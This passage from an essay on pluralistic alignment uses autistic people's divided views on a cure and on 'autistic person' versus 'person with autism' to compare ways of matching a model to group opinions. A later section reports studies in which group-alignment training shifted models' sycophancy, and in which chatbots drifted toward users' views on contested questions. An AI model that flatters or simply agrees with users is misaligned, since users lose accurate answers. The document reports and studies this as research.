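| Steerable | Follow a stated view | Help one autistic user write a letter in favour of research into a cure, and another write a letter against it |
| Distributional | Match how common each view is | When asked many times to answer as an autistic person, favour a cure about as often as autistic people do |

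Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. A correct answer is one that people can conclusively verify, or that an overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would accept. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or support from a significant part of the population. By these definitions, there is a correct answer to whether most autistic people want a cure, but there are several reasonable answers to whether anyone should look for one.

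How much support a view needs to count as reasonable is an open question. Fewer than 10% of autistic respondents to the Autistic Not Weird survey wanted a cure for themselves, so a 15% threshold would drop that view from the answer, while a 5% threshold might keep it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest polling people about which answers they find reasonable. This is fairer to small minorities than counting only those who hold a view, because someone who would refuse a cure can still think it reasonable for another person to want one.

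The distributional target suits a developer who wants to simulate a survey but works poorly for a chatbot. If ten people asked about a cure for autism, eight might hear only the case against it and one only the case for it. None of them would learn that autistic people disagree about it. A chatbot can avoid this by stating in every answer how common each view is.

### A perfect match with the subgroups reversed

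Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the distributional target as a formula. In slightly simpler notation, it is

*M*(*y* | *x*, *g*) ≈ *H*(*y* | *x*, *g*)

Here *x* is a question, *y* is one possible answer and *g* is the group. *M* is the probability that the model gives that answer, and *H* is the share of people in the group who do. A common measure of the gap is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences over all the answers and halves the sum:

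*TV* = ½ Σ |*M*(*y*) − *H*(*y*)|

It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all.

Models at the same distance from a group's answers can make very different mistakes. Suppose 10% of a group want a cure, 80% do not and 10% are unsure. A model that always answers "no" is at a distance of ½ × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.2. A model that answers "yes" 25% of the time, "no" 60% and "unsure" 15% is also at a distance of 0.2. The first model leaves out everyone who wants a cure, while the second more than doubles their share. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking separately whether a model has dropped any answer that people give.

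A perfect overall score can hide mistakes too. In Wu and Bodhwani's example, two subgroups of equal size choose between options A and B, and the model has their preferences backwards:

| | Subgroup 1 | Subgroup 2 | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who choose A | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model's answers that choose A | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Total variation distance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

A developer who tested only the whole group would report a perfect match, although the model misrepresents both subgroups.

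Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available by 14 October 2026 and found 70 relevant papers. Of these, 29 stated which target they tested and whose real opinions they compared the model with. Some tested more than one combination, giving 38 tests: 18 of the distributional target, 16 of the steerable target and only four of the Overton target. All four Overton tests used a population as a whole, and none of the 29 papers tested whether a model covers the views held within a subgroup or within a particular country. The reviewers caution that their search or criteria may have left out work that did.

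For a developer with a divided group, this is the most useful test to have. Drawing on Wu and Bodhwani's proposal, it could work as follows:

1. Recruit a good sample of each subgroup and ask everyone the same contested question. Let people answer in their own words, so that the test can include views that models rarely produce.
2. Merge answers that express the same view in different words.
3. Show the full list to members of every subgroup. Record which views they hold, which they consider defensible and where they disagree about that.
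4. Compare the model's answer with each subgroup's list.

The comparison uses two scores. *Coverage* is the share of the subgroup's views that appear in the model's answer, and *validity* is the share of views in the answer that the subgroup supports. Suppose the model presents four views about a cure. Autistic people who live independently recognize four views, three of which are in the answer, so coverage and validity are both 75%. Autistic people who need constant support recognize five views, two of which are in the answer, so coverage is 40% and validity is 50%. A model could raise its coverage by listing every opinion it can generate, but this would lower its validity. Stereotypes would also lower validity unless members of the subgroup supported them.

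Finding a view takes fewer people than measuring how common it is. If 5% of a subgroup hold a view, a random sample of 40 members has an 87% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95⁴⁰), though that person must also be able to take part.

### Rewriting the answer about a cure

To meet the Overton target, the chatbot could keep its claim that most autistic people do not want a cure but say that the evidence comes largely from people who answer online surveys. It could attribute its other claims, about autism as a difference and where the money should go, to the autistic people who make them, and then explain why others would welcome a cure.

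This would satisfy the reviewer who thought the answer dismissed those people. The other dissenter would still reject it for discussing the question at all. The chatbot can report that reviewer's reason, for instance that talk of a cure increases stigma, but it can't avoid the question without silencing the people who want a cure. The developer should record that objection as unresolved.

The steerable target applies when a user states a view. If an autistic user asks for help with a letter supporting research into a cure, the letter should make that case as well as the user would want, without a paragraph on what most autistic people think. But if a user says only that they are autistic, the model should not infer their view on a cure from the group average.

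### "Autistic person" or "person with autism"

A long answer has room for several views, but a sentence about a person usually has room for only one term. Defenders of "person with autism" (person-first language) and of "autistic person" (identity-first language) both say that their choice reduces stigma. Three large surveys of autistic adults produced very different results:

| Survey | Autistic adults | Identity-first | Person-first |
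|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 299 | 87% preferred it | 13% preferred it |
| English speakers in 30 countries | 654 | 79.5% happy to use "autistic person" | 23.9% happy to use "person with autism" |
| Netherlands | 1,026 | 22.7% preferred it | 68.3% preferred it |

The American figures come from *Preferences for identity-first versus person-first language in a US sample* (Taboas, Doepke and Zimmerman, 2022). The international figures come from *Autism‐related language preferences of English‐speaking individuals across the globe*, whose respondents could select as many terms as they liked. The Dutch survey is from *‘Autistic person’ or ‘person with autism’?* (Buijsman, Begeer and Scheeren, 2022).

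*Preferences for Identity-First and Person-First Language* (Schuck, Chetcuti and colleagues, 2025), a wider review, supports the contrast. It covers 19 studies with 6,350 participants. In ten of the 14 studies that asked which terms people preferred, more people preferred identity-first than person-first language, though 4% to 39% of participants still chose person-first. The two studies in which more people preferred person-first language were both in Dutch. All 19 studies took place online, and probably few participants had intellectual disabilities.

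Recruitment may explain part of the difference. Buijsman and colleagues suggest that earlier surveys in English attracted more activists by recruiting through social media and forums. Their own participants belonged to a national autism register, which many had joined years earlier for other reasons. But recruitment probably doesn't explain all of it. For *Language Preferences in the Dutch Autism Community*, Bosman and Thijs (2023) surveyed 215 autistic adults through personal contacts and disability-advocacy networks, and these participants still leaned towards person-first language. On a scale from 1 (really undesirable) to 7 (really desirable), they rated hearing "you have autism" 4.5 on average and hearing "you are autistic" 4.0. Bosman and Thijs suggest that identity-first terms may sound worse in Dutch because people often use the names of diseases as swear words.

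Preferences also varied within the Dutch samples. Bosman and Thijs found that identity-first language was more popular with people who identified strongly with the autism community or were diagnosed relatively late, and Buijsman and colleagues found that it was more popular with younger people and those with higher IQs. A panel from an advocacy group could therefore overstate support for identity-first language.

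A developer has several ways to choose a term. The simplest is a *majority default*. For English, "autistic person" is the obvious choice, because 79.5% of the international sample ticked it as a term they would be happy to use, compared with 23.9% for "person with autism". Only 32.4% ticked "person on the spectrum", even though it sounds like a compromise. The default should not carry over to other languages. In *Discursive constructions of autism on social media*, López-Resa, Skafle and colleagues (2026) studied 678 posts in five languages and found person-first terms most often in Norwegian and hardly at all in Georgian. However, they found the posts by searching for both person-first and identity-first terms, which limits what the counts can show about ordinary use.

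Any default wording will bother some people. *Social media shaping autism perception and identity* warns that identity-first language can alienate autistic people who prefer other terms or feel policed when others correct their wording. A chatbot that changed a user's "I have autism" to "you are autistic" would be correcting the user in this way.

Another option is for a chatbot to use the same term as the user, once the user has described themselves. *Experiences of Autism Acceptance and Mental Health in Autistic Adults* describes an online survey that asked participants at the start which term they preferred. The questions then used that term wherever appropriate, so the 38% who had not chosen identity-first language did not have to read it throughout.

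Copying the user's term works less well when the user is describing someone else. In the Dutch survey, 82.5% of parents preferred person-first language, compared with 68.3% of autistic adults, and the professionals whom Taboas and colleagues surveyed were also more likely to favour it. If a teacher asks for a letter about an autistic pupil, copying the teacher's term may go against what the pupil wants. Even copying an autistic person's own term can cause offence, as one of Bosman and Thijs's respondents explained that the same words often seemed negative when others used them.

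The remaining option is to *name the dispute*. *From diagnosis to dialogue*, a paper on older Dutch adults with a late diagnosis, uses person-first language because the people involved preferred it. The paper explains this choice in a note, acknowledges that findings from English-speaking countries differ, and expresses respect for both views. Bosman and Thijs similarly advise writers to ask people what they prefer or, if they can't, to be open about their choice. A note makes sense in a leaflet for many readers but would be tiresome in every chatbot reply. The writer also still has to pick a term for the rest of the text.

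These options work best together. A chatbot can start with the majority's term in the language of the conversation, switch when autistic users describe themselves differently, and mention the dispute when someone asks about terminology or wants text for a wide audience. This limits how often the chatbot describes people with a term they dislike, though it does not make the majority's term correct.

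### Side effects of matching a group

Training a model to reflect a group's opinions can also change how it behaves on unrelated questions. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether such training makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

The researchers adapted four small open models to 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. They used three methods for each model and group, which gave 156 versions. The first method only added a line naming the group to the prompt. The second trained the model on replies that argued for the group's most common survey answer. The third, direct preference optimization (DPO), trained the model to favour those replies over replies that argued for other answers. The training data covered up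 to 939 survey questions per group, and the researchers kept 265 others for testing.

They then measured sycophancy with seven tests that didn't mention the group. In some, the models answered factual questions after a user suggested a wrong answer, or responded when a user doubted a correct one. In others, they replied to 200 Reddit posts about conflicts in which readers had already decided that the author was in the wrong.

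DPO matched the groups' opinions best. On questions where groups differed, the models chose their own group's most common answer 40.6% of the time, up from 29.1% before training. The match improved for every group, but the models already matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap.

The effect of DPO training on sycophancy depended on whose answers were used and how sycophancy was measured. After training on Republicans' answers, all four models became less validating towards the people who wrote the Reddit posts. After training on Democrats' answers, three of the four became more validating, yet all four gave up fewer correct answers when challenged. A single average would hide such changes. Nine of the 52 DPO versions would have appeared almost unchanged on average, although at least one of each version's seven scores had moved by more than a standard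 deviation.

Zhao and colleagues point out that more validation isn't always more flattery. A model that has learned a group's views on family duty may honestly judge a family quarrel differently. The researchers also trained each version only once, so some differences between groups could be due to chance variation in training.

For a divided group, the training data matter more than the sycophancy scores. The researchers trained the model to favour a group's most common answer and reject every other answer. A question that split a group 51 to 49 supplied as many training examples as one that split it 95 to 5. If a developer used this method with autistic people's survey answers, the model would learn to argue against a cure and to reject the replies of autistic people who want one. It could score well on matching the group without representing the disagreement within it.

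Learning from individuals avoids this problem. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 chatbot requests from 0 to 100. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests, such as a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. Reviewers' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, while the content of the requests explained 27.3%.

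The team then gave GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 of the requests and asked it to predict ratings of the other 50. With a person's own ratings as examples, its predictions were off by an average of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the panel's average ratings as examples, the error was 0.254, hardly better than the 0.263 with no ratings. GPT-5 did about the same. The requests were not about the reviewers' own groups, so a shared identity might matter more for the outputs discussed here. Still, the result favours steering a model by what a person has said rather than by that person's group.

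Steering a model by what a person has said risks making it agree with that person. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that a model which agrees with each user can appear pluralistic across all its users because it repeats the full range of their opinions, but each user hears only their own. In a small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both since replaced, tended to move towards the user's opinion on contested questions and scored poorly on whether they changed position for good reasons.

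A chatbot that follows a user's view should therefore still be accurate about what other people think. It can help an autistic user argue for research into a cure, but if the user asks whether most autistic people agree, it should answer that surveys suggest they do not.

### False balance, stereotypes and facts

Covering every reasonable view can create a false balance. Two paragraphs of equal length, one for a cure and one against, would make a view held by fewer than one respondent in ten look as common as its opposite. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Counting views would not help, because the count depends on how the writer divides them. For example, "Autism is part of who I am" and "autism is a difference" could count as one view or two. Wu and Bodhwani note that splitting a view in two can increase its influence without anyone changing their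 mind.

Stating percentages can also encourage stereotyping if people assume that what is true of most of a group is true of each member, which is a form of the ecological fallacy. A chatbot that assumed from the American survey that every autistic user prefers identity-first language would be wrong for about one person in eight, even if the survey is accurate. It is safer to say that most autistic people surveyed in English prefer identity-first terms but a sizeable minority do not, and then ask the person concerned.

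On questions of fact, the percentage of a group that holds a view doesn't show whether the view is true. If 30% of a group believed that vaccines cause autism, a model that matched the group's opinions would give that false answer 30% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues recognize that a distributional model repeats harmful views as often as people hold them, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. But their definition of a correct answer includes any answer that an overwhelming majority would accept, and such a majority can be wrong. For questions of fact, the developer should rely on evidence and ignore that part of the definition.

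Disputes over terms involve facts as well as preferences. Autistic people can say whether they prefer "person with autism", but finding out whether the phrase changes how others see them takes experiments. Spilfogel, Teunissen and Kamenetsky (2026), in *Person-First or Identity-First*, asked 238 people aged 18 to 30 how important various characteristics were to a person's identity. Describing the person in person-first or identity-first language made no difference to the ratings. The experiment doesn't settle whether either form reduces stigma, and a vote among autistic reviewers wouldn't either.

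### What to disclose

Readers learn very little from a report that says only "Autistic reviewers approved this answer". Wu and Bodhwani propose that reports on pluralistic alignment should state, at a minimum, which target the developers tested, whose judgements they used, how they collected those judgements, how they obtained the model's answers and which measure they applied. Reports should also give the number of people and the uncertainty for each subgroup's results. The method of obtaining answers matters because a model's direct estimate of the percentage choosing each answer can differ from the percentages obtained by having it answer the question 100 times.

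A report on a divided group also needs the dissenters' reasons. For the invented review of the advice about a late autism assessment, a useful report would include the following:

| What to disclose | In the invented review | What readers could otherwise miss |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviewed | 40 autistic people, 10 diagnosed in childhood and 30 as adults | Nobody without a diagnosis took part |
| How the developer recruited them | Through one online forum | The forum attracts mostly people diagnosed as adults |
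| What they judged | Whether the answer is harmful | Nobody checked whether it is accurate |
| Spread by subgroup | 2 of 10 and 24 of 30 called it harmful | The subgroups disagree |
| Rule for the verdict | Weighting to population shares, which gives 38% "harmful" (95% interval about 20% to 56%) | A simple majority vote would reverse the verdict |
| Dissenting reasons | For example, that a late diagnosis brought support at work | What a user could lose by following the advice |

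The developer should also explain how it used the result, and present that decision as its own. A developer can defensibly build a model that aims to reproduce members' opinions or one that deliberately gives neglected opinions more space, but readers need to know which one they are reading.

In a small group, these details can identify people. If only two reviewers on a panel do not speak, a table of results for nonspeaking reviewers could let their friends or carers work out which reviewer objected. The developer can agree with reviewers beforehand on what it will publish, and it can report the reasons for an objection without naming the subgroup it came from.
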